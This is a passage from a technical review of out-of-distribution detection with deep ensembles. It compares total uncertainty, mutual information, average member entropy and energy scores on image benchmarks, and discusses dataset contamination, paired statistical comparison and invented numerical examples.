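An image can also be mislabeled as OOD when it contains an ID object. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of several OOD sets for ImageNet and found two causes. Sometimes the OOD class overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, SSB-hard includes "rainbow lorikeet", and ImageNet has "lorikeet". In other cases the class is new, but the image also shows an object from an ImageNet class, as with the "striped" images in Textures, which often show a zebra.

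If a detector scores the ID images left in the OOD set like any other ID images, they receive a higher uncertainty score than ordinary ID images in only half of all pairs. If they make up a share c of the OOD set, the AUROC can therefore be at most 1 − c/2.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
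| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 0.99 |
| NINCO | none | 1.00 |

FPR@95 worsens even more. On SSB-hard, the same otherwise perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of about 40% if ID is the positive class and about 88% if OOD is.

A real detector can exceed these limits only by giving high scores to images it should accept, so contamination can penalise better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted this as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an OOD image. On Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images containing ID objects.

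Cleaning the sets can also change the gap between two scores. On Species, it improved FPR@95 by 25.6% for softmax confidence, but by 33.2% for a score based on distances between the network's internal features. Uncleaned sets could therefore hide a difference between total uncertainty and MI. If the ID images left in the OOD set score like other ID images on both measures, a real AUROC gap of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.03 on SSB-hard. The leftover images could also favour total uncertainty. An image with several objects may have high total uncertainty because more than one label fits, and flagging it would then raise the AUROC for total uncertainty even though the image isn't OOD.

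Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a remedy. They inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses displayed beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and discarded doubtful cases. Their rules were strict enough to exclude the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though that class's scientific label refers only to the Bornean species. The dataset is clean but small. They chose its 64 classes deliberately, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be given.

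Contamination may still affect current results. In the *probly* benchmark, a deep ensemble's MI had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO. If the clean part of SSB-hard were as difficult as NINCO, contamination alone would lower the AUROC from 0.849 to about 0.70. It could explain the whole difference, although the SSB-hard classes may also be harder to detect.

### Comparing two scores fairly

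A fair comparison computes total uncertainty and MI from the same trained networks, which requires no extra training. Researchers often compare an ensemble's MI with a single network's entropy instead, but then a difference in AUROC could come from the ensemble's additional networks as well as from the choice of score. Wang and colleagues based their 2026 study on this principle of using the same networks. They computed six epistemic scores from each model's predictions and attributed any difference in AUROC to the scores.

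The comparison also needs several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so changing it slightly changes the AUROC. Hofman and colleagues used three seeds for *probly*, Mucsányi and colleagues used five, and Wang and colleagues used ten. Ten runs of a five-member ensemble require training 50 networks.

The comparison should then be paired, meaning that the researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other within each seed before averaging. An invented example shows the benefit:

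| Seed | Total | MI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.791 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.012 |

The two columns of AUROCs overlap heavily, but a seed that gives a high AUROC for one score also gives a high AUROC for the other. Subtracting the two AUROCs for each seed removes this shared variation. The 95% confidence interval for the paired difference is about 0.009 to 0.013, so total uncertainty is clearly ahead, by a small margin. Treating the columns as unrelated samples gives a much wider interval, roughly −0.013 to 0.035, which leaves open which score is better. Readers can't compute the paired interval from published tables that give only a mean and a standard deviation for each score.

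Wang and colleagues instead used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. With three seeds, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8, so no result can reach the usual 5% level. The minimum falls to 1/32 with five seeds and 1/1,024 with ten. Unlike an interval, the test doesn't show how large the difference is.

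Repeating the training with different seeds does not account for chance in the choice of test images, because every seed uses the same ones. To account for this as well, researchers can resample the ID and OOD images with replacement many times and compute the difference between the two AUROCs each time. Neither method accounts for the choice of OOD dataset, so researchers should report the results for each dataset separately.

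Averaging AUROC over OOD datasets can hide that the better score varies between them. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Wang and colleagues compared MI with a score based on the variance of each class probability. MI had a higher AUROC on Fashion-MNIST (0.864 against 0.847) but a slightly lower one on SVHN (0.766 against 0.769), so the average favours MI. Results on one ID dataset may also not hold on another. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues found that method rankings differed greatly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of their thirteen tasks.

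Finally, researchers must not use the OOD test data to choose the score. Trying many scores on that data and reporting the best one inflates the AUROC, because part of the best score's lead is luck. Fitting a detector to the test conditions has a similar effect. In the 2024 benchmark, the winning method had been trained on ImageNet-C corruptions of severity two, the same kind it then had to detect. Its lead disappeared at severity three. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning on OOD images from classes that do not appear in the OOD test set. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes.

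Reporting the best score for each method can still make sense for comparing methods. Mucsányi and colleagues considered up to fourteen ways of turning a model's predictions into a score and reported the best-performing one, so that a poor choice of score wouldn't make a method look worse than it is. The choice mattered for a shallow ensemble, whose members share all but their last layers. It was the best of the methods that produce several predictions per input, but with MI as its score it did no better than a single ordinary network. However, a table of best scores doesn't show whether total uncertainty or MI detects better, because the score changes from one method to the next.

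### Benchmarks that assign a score to each task

The main results of the 2026 *probly* benchmark, which covers 23 methods, can't be used to compare epistemic and total scores. Hofman and colleagues deliberately used epistemic scores for OOD detection and total scores for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) had already argued in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single uncertainty measure suits every task.

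The case for total uncertainty in selective prediction is strong because a wrong answer does the same harm whether ambiguity or ignorance caused it. Paplhám and colleagues note that the optimal rule is to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss from both sources together. No similar theorem supports epistemic scores for OOD detection, where the optimal score is the density ratio, which is neither epistemic nor total uncertainty.

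*probly* reports a far-OOD AUROC of 0.820 for the MI of a deep ensemble on ImageNet, but its main results don't give the AUROC for the same networks' total uncertainty. A supplementary experiment replaces entropy with other loss functions but still uses only the epistemic part for OOD detection. Wang and colleagues' six scores are all epistemic, and Paplhám and colleagues also evaluate each method by its epistemic estimate. These three benchmarks from 2026 can show which epistemic score or method detects OOD inputs best, but not whether total uncertainty would have done better.

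The missing comparison would only require computing the entropy of each averaged prediction, with no new training. Hofman and colleagues did compare total uncertainty with mutual information (MI) for active learning. On one artificial dataset, a deep ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the rounds of labelling, was 0.857 when it chose inputs by total uncertainty and 0.783 when it chose them by MI. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.843 with either score.

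## Why total uncertainty often detects better

Total uncertainty is the sum of MI and average member entropy, so it can beat MI only if average member entropy helps to separate OOD from ID inputs. On many image datasets, average member entropy detects OOD inputs well, often better than MI. This measure is called "aleatoric" uncertainty, although the term has no proper meaning for a shoe shown to a digit classifier.

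### Five networks and nine OOD sets

In 2022, Xia and Bouganis compared the scores on a deep ensemble of five ResNet-50 image classifiers. They trained all five on ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and changed only the random seed. The individual networks misclassified 19.0% of the test images on average, and the ensemble misclassified 16.3%.

The nine OOD sets ranged from close to the training data to very far from it. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes. Caltech-45, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures show other objects, species and patterns. Two medical sets contain colonoscopy frames and microscope images of colorectal cancer, and another set is random noise. ImageNet-O contains deliberately misleading images.

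| Score | AUROC, mean of nine sets | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| MI | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Averaged energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the last row averages it over the five networks.

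On average, MI came last, even behind a single network's entropy. On iNaturalist, MI's FPR@95 was 90%, compared with 57% for total uncertainty and 59% for a single network's entropy.

Xia and Bouganis built only one ensemble, so the difference of 0.001 between total uncertainty and average member entropy means little. MI's deficit of 0.047 is harder to attribute to chance, because two standard deviations of a single network's AUROC was only about 0.01 on the four sets of photographs closest to ordinary ImageNet images.

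### Unsure networks disagree less

Xia and Bouganis attribute MI's poor result to the individual networks, which usually make uncertain predictions on OOD images. MI stays low because the networks can't disagree confidently.

An invented example shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose five networks see an ID photograph of a husky. Four give 0.95 to "husky" and 0.05 to "wolf", and the fifth does the opposite. They then see an OOD image, for which each network spreads its probability over the same ten classes. Each has a different favourite, to which it gives 0.28, and it gives 0.08 to each of the other nine. In nats, the scores are:

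| Image | Average member entropy | MI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (ID) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| OOD image | 2.17 | 0.11 | 2.28 |

All five networks predict different classes for the OOD image, yet its MI is less than a third of the husky's. MI rises more when one network confidently predicts a different class from the rest than when all five predict different classes with low confidence. Total uncertainty ranks the two images correctly because the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is much higher for the OOD image.

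In the 2022 paper, Xia and Bouganis write that average member entropy is "much lower" on OOD data, which is almost certainly a slip for "much higher". Their argument only works if it is higher, and the caption of the figure they refer to describes OOD data with high average entropy and low MI. Their AUROC of 0.881 for average member entropy also means that it was usually higher on OOD images.

MI subtracts the members' average uncertainty from total uncertainty, so if two images have the same total uncertainty, MI ranks the one with the more confident members as more likely to be OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues similarly prove that if two images have similar total uncertainty and one has clearly higher MI, at least one member must be less uncertain about the image with higher MI. When OOD images typically make members less confident, the members' uncertainty is useful evidence that an image is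 OOD, but subtracting it lowers the image's score.

The more uncertain members are on average, the less room they have to disagree. Total uncertainty can't exceed ln K for K classes, so MI can't exceed ln K minus the average member entropy. This limit is tight with two classes. If the average member entropy is 0.611 nats, MI can be at most 0.082 nats, because total uncertainty can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

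With 200 classes, the limit is much looser. Five members could reach the maximum MI of ln 5 even if each spread its probability evenly over 40 classes, as long as no two members shared a class. Real networks don't divide the classes this way. They learn from the same images, so they probably spread their probability over many of the same classes. Xia and Bouganis's explanation is therefore mostly a claim about how trained networks behave, supported more by their plots than by the arithmetic.

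### Smaller gaps on CIFAR

MI does much better on the smaller CIFAR images. In the 2023 version of the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two scores on ensembles of five Wide-ResNet-28-10s, which have fewer but wider layers than a ResNet-50. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

| ID data | OOD data | Single-network entropy | Total | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
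| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.828 |

In four of the five rows, total uncertainty and MI differ by less than 0.01. Total uncertainty has a clear lead only with CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. That row also has the largest reported variation, at ±0.009 for total uncertainty and ±0.015 for MI. MI leads by 0.008 with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. This lead is small, but the reported variation is only ±0.0003 for each score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

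Mukhoti and colleagues had argued for the epistemic score, but it rarely detected better than total uncertainty. Their explanation is that if either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is known to be low, total uncertainty is a good measure of the other. Few CIFAR images are ambiguous, so high total uncertainty there usually comes from an unfamiliar image.

Schweighofer and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024 for a broader set of results. They trained deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and tested each on the other three datasets and on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, giving 16 pairs of ID and OOD data. The entropy of the averaged prediction and the total based on pairwise KL had the highest average AUROCs. An epistemic measure came first on only one pair, Tiny ImageNet against SVHN. Two other network designs gave consistent results. In a separate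 test on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, epistemic measures did better.

They also varied how they produced the ensemble members. In the first version of their paper, total uncertainty again did best with MC dropout when they averaged over all pairs. But for a dropout network trained on Tiny ImageNet, epistemic measures were best at detecting both CIFAR sets. With the Laplace approximation, the total scores and their aleatoric parts did about equally well, and the epistemic scores again did worse.

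Low noise in the ID data partly explains these results. Few ID images are ambiguous enough to cause false alarms, so average member entropy does little harm. That alone would only let total uncertainty tie with MI. For total uncertainty to detect better, OOD images must also raise the members' own entropy, as Xia and Bouganis observed.

According to *Position*, the 2026 paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, an appendix of *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) also reports that aleatoric scores detect OOD inputs better than epistemic ones. That paper derives its scores from a model's expected loss, which gives many of the usual entropy-based measures when the loss is log loss. The agreement therefore comes from closely related scores.

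### Two parts that rise together

Images with high aleatoric uncertainty usually have high epistemic uncertainty too, which makes separating the two less useful. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues measured this on ImageNet for twelve methods that produce several predictions per image, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between average member entropy (the aleatoric part) and MI (the epistemic part) ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the two scores put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

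Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks train on fewer of them and should have more epistemic uncertainty about them too. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. They computed these estimates with another decomposition, which measures disagreement around a different kind of average. The correlation was at most 0.45, and they concluded that the formulas cause most of the remaining correlation between the two estimates.

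The true unavoidable share could be somewhat higher than 0.45, because disagreement among only a few annotators per image is a noisy measure of ambiguity, and noise lowers a correlation. But the two kinds of uncertainty don't have to be as strongly correlated as MI and average member entropy are. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's entropy with a separate detector based on distances between internal features.

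Noisy labels don't seem to cause the link either. For *Position*, Adrià Aldomà, Unai Gurbindo and Axel Brando swapped between none and half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in CIFAR-10's training data. As the theory predicts, more noise raised the average member entropy over the whole test set but left the mean MI about the same. Within the test set, however, images with higher average member entropy still had higher MI, and this relationship barely changed with the amount of noise. Splitting total uncertainty into these two parts therefore worked as expected only for the dataset as a whole, whereas an OOD detector has to judge individual images.

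If the two parts, MI and average member entropy, ranked all images in the same order, they and their sum would have the same AUROC. With a correlation of 0.78 or even 0.9, their AUROCs can still differ, and on ImageNet the aleatoric part usually had the higher one. In their appendix, Mucsányi and colleagues report that aleatoric estimates were "almost always better" than epistemic ones at detecting OOD images. Conversely, they were surprised that epistemic estimates did notably well at predicting where human annotators disagree.

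The size of the advantage depended on the method. One method replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which outputs a distribution over logits for each image. For this method, average member entropy clearly beat the disagreement scores at all five levels of corruption. With MC dropout, the disagreement scores did about as well under mild corruption but worse as it became more severe. This fits Xia and Bouganis's explanation that as an image becomes more corrupted, each prediction becomes less certain, so confident disagreement becomes rarer.

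This benchmark's OOD images are corrupted photographs of familiar classes, so their aleatoric uncertainty is well defined. Blur may really increase it, because even a person could no longer tell a dog's breed. Part of the aleatoric score's success here could come from measuring ambiguity correctly. The same explanation can't apply to iNaturalist plants, because none of the 200 labels is right for them.

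Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that users should choose a score by its measured performance rather than its name. This is sensible but gives little guidance to someone who can't predict what kind of OOD input will appear.

### Detecting alone and adding information

The 2026 experiments for *Position* seem to contradict the DDU results, in which Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.972 for MI on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando trained ensembles of five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images, and sorted the images by a lower bound on total uncertainty. SVHN images became more common as the bound increased, but they did not have systematically higher MI than CIFAR-10 images with a similar bound.

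Both results can be true because AUROC measures how well MI detects OOD images when it is the only score, whereas the comparison in *Position* concerns whether MI adds anything once the images' entropy is known.

Suppose, for example, that MI depends only on average member entropy, and is low when the members are confident and high when they are unsure. Suppose also that the members are confident on 95% of ID images and unsure on 95% of OOD images. MI then has an AUROC of 0.95, but so does average member entropy, and MI can't separate ID from OOD images that have the same average member entropy.

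MI can have a high AUROC even if it ranks ID images above OOD images at every level of entropy. Suppose that among the confident images, and again among the unsure ones, each ID image has slightly higher MI than each OOD image. MI then misranks every pair at the same level. It still ranks a pair correctly whenever the OOD image is at the unsure level and the ID image at the confident level, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 of all pairs, so its AUROC is 0.90.

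The results for *Position* suggest that something like this happened. When the researchers increased the share of SVHN images in the test set, the mean MI at a given average member entropy fell. The networks were the same, so the added SVHN images must have had lower MI than CIFAR-10 images with the same average entropy.

The small networks also classified only about 68% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the DDU ensembles reached 96.6%. An accurate ensemble is confident about nearly all ID images, so even a score that merely follows entropy separates them well from house numbers. A weak network is unsure about many ID images, so their scores overlap with those of the OOD images. *Position* gives no AUROC for MI, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in accuracy.

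*Position* also reports accuracy on the remaining images as the most uncertain ones are removed step by step, counting SVHN images as errors. Accuracy improved least when images were removed by MI, and more when they were removed by average member entropy or softmax confidence. This shows that MI was worse at finding misclassified CIFAR-10 images and OOD images together, which is weaker evidence about OOD detection alone. With a single network at 68% accuracy, misclassified CIFAR-10 images would make up about 26% of the mixture, more than the 20% that came from SVHN.

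To see what MI adds to average member entropy, Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared the MI of ImageNet-200 images and OOD images with the same average member entropy. In most cases they plotted, the distribution of MI was almost the same for both groups. On Textures, MI was slightly higher for the OOD images, and total uncertainty detected them better than average member entropy did. On iNaturalist, adding MI to average member entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.911.

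MI also varied much less from image to image than average member entropy did, so ranking images by total uncertainty gave mostly the same order as ranking them by average entropy. The two scores therefore had nearly the same AUROC throughout, and total uncertainty lost little AUROC when MI was unhelpful.

CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet is an exception, where MI had a higher AUROC than total uncertainty. If MI only followed average member entropy, MI and total uncertainty would rank all images the same way and have equal AUROCs. For those networks and images, disagreement therefore contained information that average member entropy lacked, and adding the average entropy made detection slightly worse.

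### Why an ensemble still helps

Ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks, even though disagreement between their members is often a poor OOD score. Average member entropy does not depend on whether the members agree, yet in the 2022 experiment it raised the mean AUROC from 0.860 for one network to 0.881.

Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate OOD detector. Each one makes mistakes, but not always on the same images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. In the following invented example, two networks score two ID images and two OOD images:

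| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| ID image B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| OOD image C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| OOD image D | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Network 1 wrongly scores B above D, and network 2 wrongly scores A above C. Each gets three of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. The average gets all four right, for an AUROC of 1.

This works only if the networks make different errors, so five identical copies of one network would gain nothing. The detector still doesn't need to measure how much the networks disagree about a particular image.

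Xia and Bouganis also give a mathematical argument for averaging the networks' uncertainty scores. They rescale each score so that it can serve as a probability that the image is OOD. Averaging the scores is then the same as averaging these probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the networks' average log loss. For example, if two networks give an OOD image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511.

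This guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, so the best single network could still beat the ensemble. It also applies to log loss, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which averaging doesn't necessarily improve. The improvement in AUROC in the 2022 study is therefore an experimental result. The DDU paper also supports it, since total uncertainty beat a single network's entropy in all five of its CIFAR comparisons.

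### Averaging energy instead

If an ensemble works by averaging OOD detectors, a user could start from a better detector than entropy. Xia and Bouganis chose energy, with the formula

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

where vₖ is the logit for class k. A higher energy means that the input is more likely to be OOD. One very large logit is enough to make the energy low, and it is high only when all the logits are small.

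Energy uses information that the softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same class probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, about 0.88 and 0.12, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. Entropy, MI and total uncertainty are therefore the same in both cases. The energies are −10.13 and −2.13, so the second input scores as much less familiar.

In Xia and Bouganis's 2022 study, the energy of a single network had a mean AUROC of 0.886, slightly above the 0.882 that total uncertainty reached with five networks. Averaging energy over the ensemble raised the mean AUROC to 0.902, the best result in the study, and lowered the mean FPR@95 to 43%, compared with 58% for total uncertainty and 79% for MI. Xia and Bouganis expect averaging to also improve other detectors that beat a single network's entropy.

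Energy's advantage did not hold on Near-ImageNet-200, the set most similar to the training data, where averaged energy had an AUROC of 0.776, below total uncertainty and even slightly below MI. In the 2023 CIFAR comparisons by Mukhoti and colleagues, the AUROC of a single network's energy was within 0.006 of that of its entropy on every pair, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not force the logits to be larger overall for familiar images, and whether they are depends on the network and the data.

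Energy is also hard to classify as either total or epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues listed it as an epistemic score because one can interpret the sum of exponentiated logits as a rough measure of how common an input is. But energy needs only one network and doesn't measure disagreement, so its success on ImageNet-200 isn't evidence for MI.

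## When epistemic uncertainty detects better

Total uncertainty usually beats MI on ordinary image benchmarks because OOD images raise the average member entropy, which MI leaves out. MI does better when average member entropy is misleading. This can happen when many ID inputs are ambiguous and so also have high average member entropy, or when ensemble members are each confident about OOD inputs but disagree with one another.

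### How much ambiguity it takes

AUROC compares random pairs of OOD and ID inputs. If a share a of the ID inputs is ambiguous and the rest are clear, that share of the pairs contains an ambiguous ID input. Therefore:

AUROC = (1 − a) · AUROC(clear) + a · AUROC(ambiguous)

Each AUROC on the right compares all the OOD inputs with only the clear or only the ambiguous ID inputs. As a grows from 0 to 1, the overall AUROC changes linearly from the first value to the second.

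In an invented example, total uncertainty distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs from clear in-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.97, but from ambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Mutual information (MI) has an AUROC of 0.94 for the clear inputs and 0.85 for the ambiguous ones.

| Ambiguous share of ID inputs | Total | MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| 5% | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| 9.1% | 0.932 | 0.932 |
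| 20% | 0.886 | 0.922 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.895 |

Total uncertainty has an AUROC 0.03 higher than MI on clear inputs, but MI's is 0.30 higher on ambiguous ones. If a is the share of ambiguous inputs, the two scores tie when 0.03 · (1 − a) = 0.30 · a, which gives a = 0.03/0.33, or about 9%. MI detects better above that share, which is small because MI's advantage on ambiguous inputs is ten times total uncertainty's advantage on clear ones.

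*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, states that total uncertainty is a reliable OOD score only if there are no ambiguous inputs. The formula gives a less strict condition. In the example, total uncertainty remains the better score until nearly one ID input in eleven is ambiguous. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) more cautiously suggests that MI may be more robust on noisy ID data but is not the best score on curated data.

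The straight line is exact only if the networks stay the same. Adding ambiguous inputs to the training data as well would change the networks and could change all four AUROCs in the example. Ambiguity is a matter of degree, so ID inputs could be split into more than two groups, but the overall AUROC would still be the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by their shares.

MI can be the better choice even below the crossover if false alarms must be rare. When 5% of ID inputs are ambiguous, total uncertainty still has the higher AUROC. But if a user can flag only 1% of ID inputs, and the ambiguous inputs have the highest total uncertainty of all ID inputs, the threshold must be high enough to flag only a fifth of the ambiguous inputs. If OOD inputs score much like ambiguous ones, as an AUROC of 0.55 suggests, total uncertainty will detect little more than a fifth of the OOD inputs at that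 threshold.

### Digits with several plausible labels

In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of clear and ambiguous digits. Half of it is ordinary MNIST, and the other half, Ambiguous-MNIST, consists of images that a generative network made by blending two digits. Each blended image has several labels, drawn from the predictions of an ensemble trained on MNIST.

With Fashion-MNIST clothing images as the OOD data, the entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three network designs. Half the digits are ambiguous, so this is the plain average of the AUROCs for clear and ambiguous digits. If entropy separated the clear digits from clothing perfectly, its AUROC for the ambiguous digits was only 0.66 to 0.68.

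These AUROCs are all for single networks, so they don't test MI. The successful score was the density of a network's internal features, another epistemic measure. Its AUROC was 0.999 with one network design but only 0.71 with another.

The same paper does compare MI and total uncertainty on ambiguous digits, but for active learning. An ensemble of three networks started with 20 labelled digits and chose more from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. Choosing by MI gave clearly higher accuracy than choosing by total uncertainty. The difference was smaller with a pool of clean MNIST digits, where the ensemble needed 155 labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy with MI and 185 with total uncertainty.

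Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the success of total uncertainty on curated data to low aleatoric uncertainty. That explanation does not apply to Dirty-MNIST, where a high total could come from either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

The dataset is also unusually favourable to MI. To remove meaningless images, the researchers filtered the blended digits by an ensemble's MI, so networks probably tend to agree on those that remained. Each image also had several labels, which let the networks learn that it was ambiguous. Natural data is usually not filtered this way and often has only one label per image.

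### Photographs, faces and medical scans

The formula also helps interpret the AUROC of about 0.6 that Li and colleagues reported in 2025 for ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label. They used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes. The networks they tested included one pre-trained on internet-scale data.

The 0.6 estimates AUROC(ambiguous) for scores that, like total uncertainty, include ambiguity, so such scores are weak on natural ambiguous images as well as artificial digits. The scores came from single networks, so the experiment doesn't test MI.

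Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained an ensemble of five networks on FERPlus, a set of face photographs for which ten people each voted on the emotion shown. They created OOD images by corrupting the faces, for example with noise, blur or a patch over the centre, and compared how well each uncertainty score ranked corrupted faces above ambiguous ID faces.

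| Score | AUROC against ambiguous faces |
|---|---|
| Confidence of a single network | 0.396 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.453 |
| MI | 0.492 |

MI had the highest AUROC, as the usual argument predicts, but it was still slightly below the 0.5 of random guessing. When both detectors rejected 70% of the corrupted faces, MI kept 18% of the ambiguous faces and a single network's confidence kept 9.8%. Inoshita and Ueno emphasise that MI kept 1.8 times as many, but rejecting 70% of all faces at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous ones.

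MI did poorly here partly because it also rises with ambiguity. Its rank correlation with the annotators' disagreement was 0.59, not far below the 0.66 for average member entropy. This may be because the networks were trained on a single label per face, so each may have learned to predict a different emotion for a face that divided the annotators. Their disagreement would then raise MI on a familiar kind of input, making it look unfamiliar.

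The type of OOD input mattered too. Many mildly corrupted faces are still easy to read, which lowers every method's AUROC. At the highest severity, MI had an average AUROC of 0.699 across five main types of corruption, compared with 0.663 for a single network's confidence. MI's advantage was largest on pixelated faces, at 0.111, but it did worse than confidence by 0.042 when the centre of the face was covered. On 176 images with no face, MI had an AUROC of 0.754.

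Medical segmentation looks more promising for MI. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "tumour" or "background", to every pixel. Pixels along the edge of a tumour are ambiguous in most scans, so even ID images contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of uncertainty methods on lung CT scans, MRI scans of tumours behind the nose, and photographs of the retina. Four or five experts had outlined the relevant structures in each image. The OOD images were scans with artificial noise, blur or similar changes, and retina photographs from different cameras. Mutual information (MI) detected these better than average member entropy did for most combinations, and MI from deep ensembles clearly worked best.

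Christensen and colleagues did not use total uncertainty for OOD detection. But for every method with several sets of network weights, MI was on average less than a fifth of average member entropy, so total uncertainty would probably have ranked the images much as average member entropy did. The result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that MI would also have detected OOD images better than total uncertainty.

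In segmentation, the comparison can also depend on how the pixels' scores are combined into one score for the image. A large tumour has a longer edge and therefore more uncertain pixels, so a simple average can make every large tumour look OOD. Christensen and colleagues divided the total by the edge length. This choice mattered a lot on the lung scans but less on the other two datasets.

According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier segmentation benchmark, ValUES (2024), found that the score theory recommends for a task often isn't the one that performs best. They criticise ValUES for simulating ambiguity by randomly flipping labels in street scenes, which they consider a poor imitation of real disagreement between experts. Their own data has real disagreement, but its OOD images all show familiar structures with a changed appearance, so it can't be used to test whether MI is better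 at detecting new classes in ambiguous data.

### Confident networks that disagree

MI's advantage on ordinary photographs is clearest on ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images on which a trained ResNet was confident. Mukhoti and colleagues tested three-network ensembles on it in the 2023 version of their paper, with ImageNet as the ID data.

| Network design | Entropy of a single network | Total | MI |
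|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.527 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 0.507 | 0.587 | 0.606 |

Mutual information (MI) beat total uncertainty with all three designs. Xia and Bouganis (2022) also found that MI was the best score on ImageNet-O. Total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.792 in their test, which had only 200 in-distribution classes. They suggest that the way the images were selected made each network more confident, which let the networks disagree more strongly.

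Selecting images this way puts entropy at a disadvantage because it discards the OOD images that made the selecting network uncertain, which are the ones that entropy detects best. Other networks trained on the same data tend to be confident about many of the same images, so a single network's entropy performs close to random guessing in the table. But these networks may be confident in different classes, with one predicting a lizard and another a leaf for the same image. The selection therefore removes much of the signal in average member entropy but leaves the signal in disagreement.

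An invented example with three networks and two classes shows the effect. For an ambiguous ID image, every network gives each class a probability of 0.5. For an OOD image, two networks give 0.97 to the first class and the third gives 0.97 to the second. The scores in nats are:

| Image | Average member entropy | MI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ID image | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| OOD image | 0.135 | 0.508 | 0.643 |

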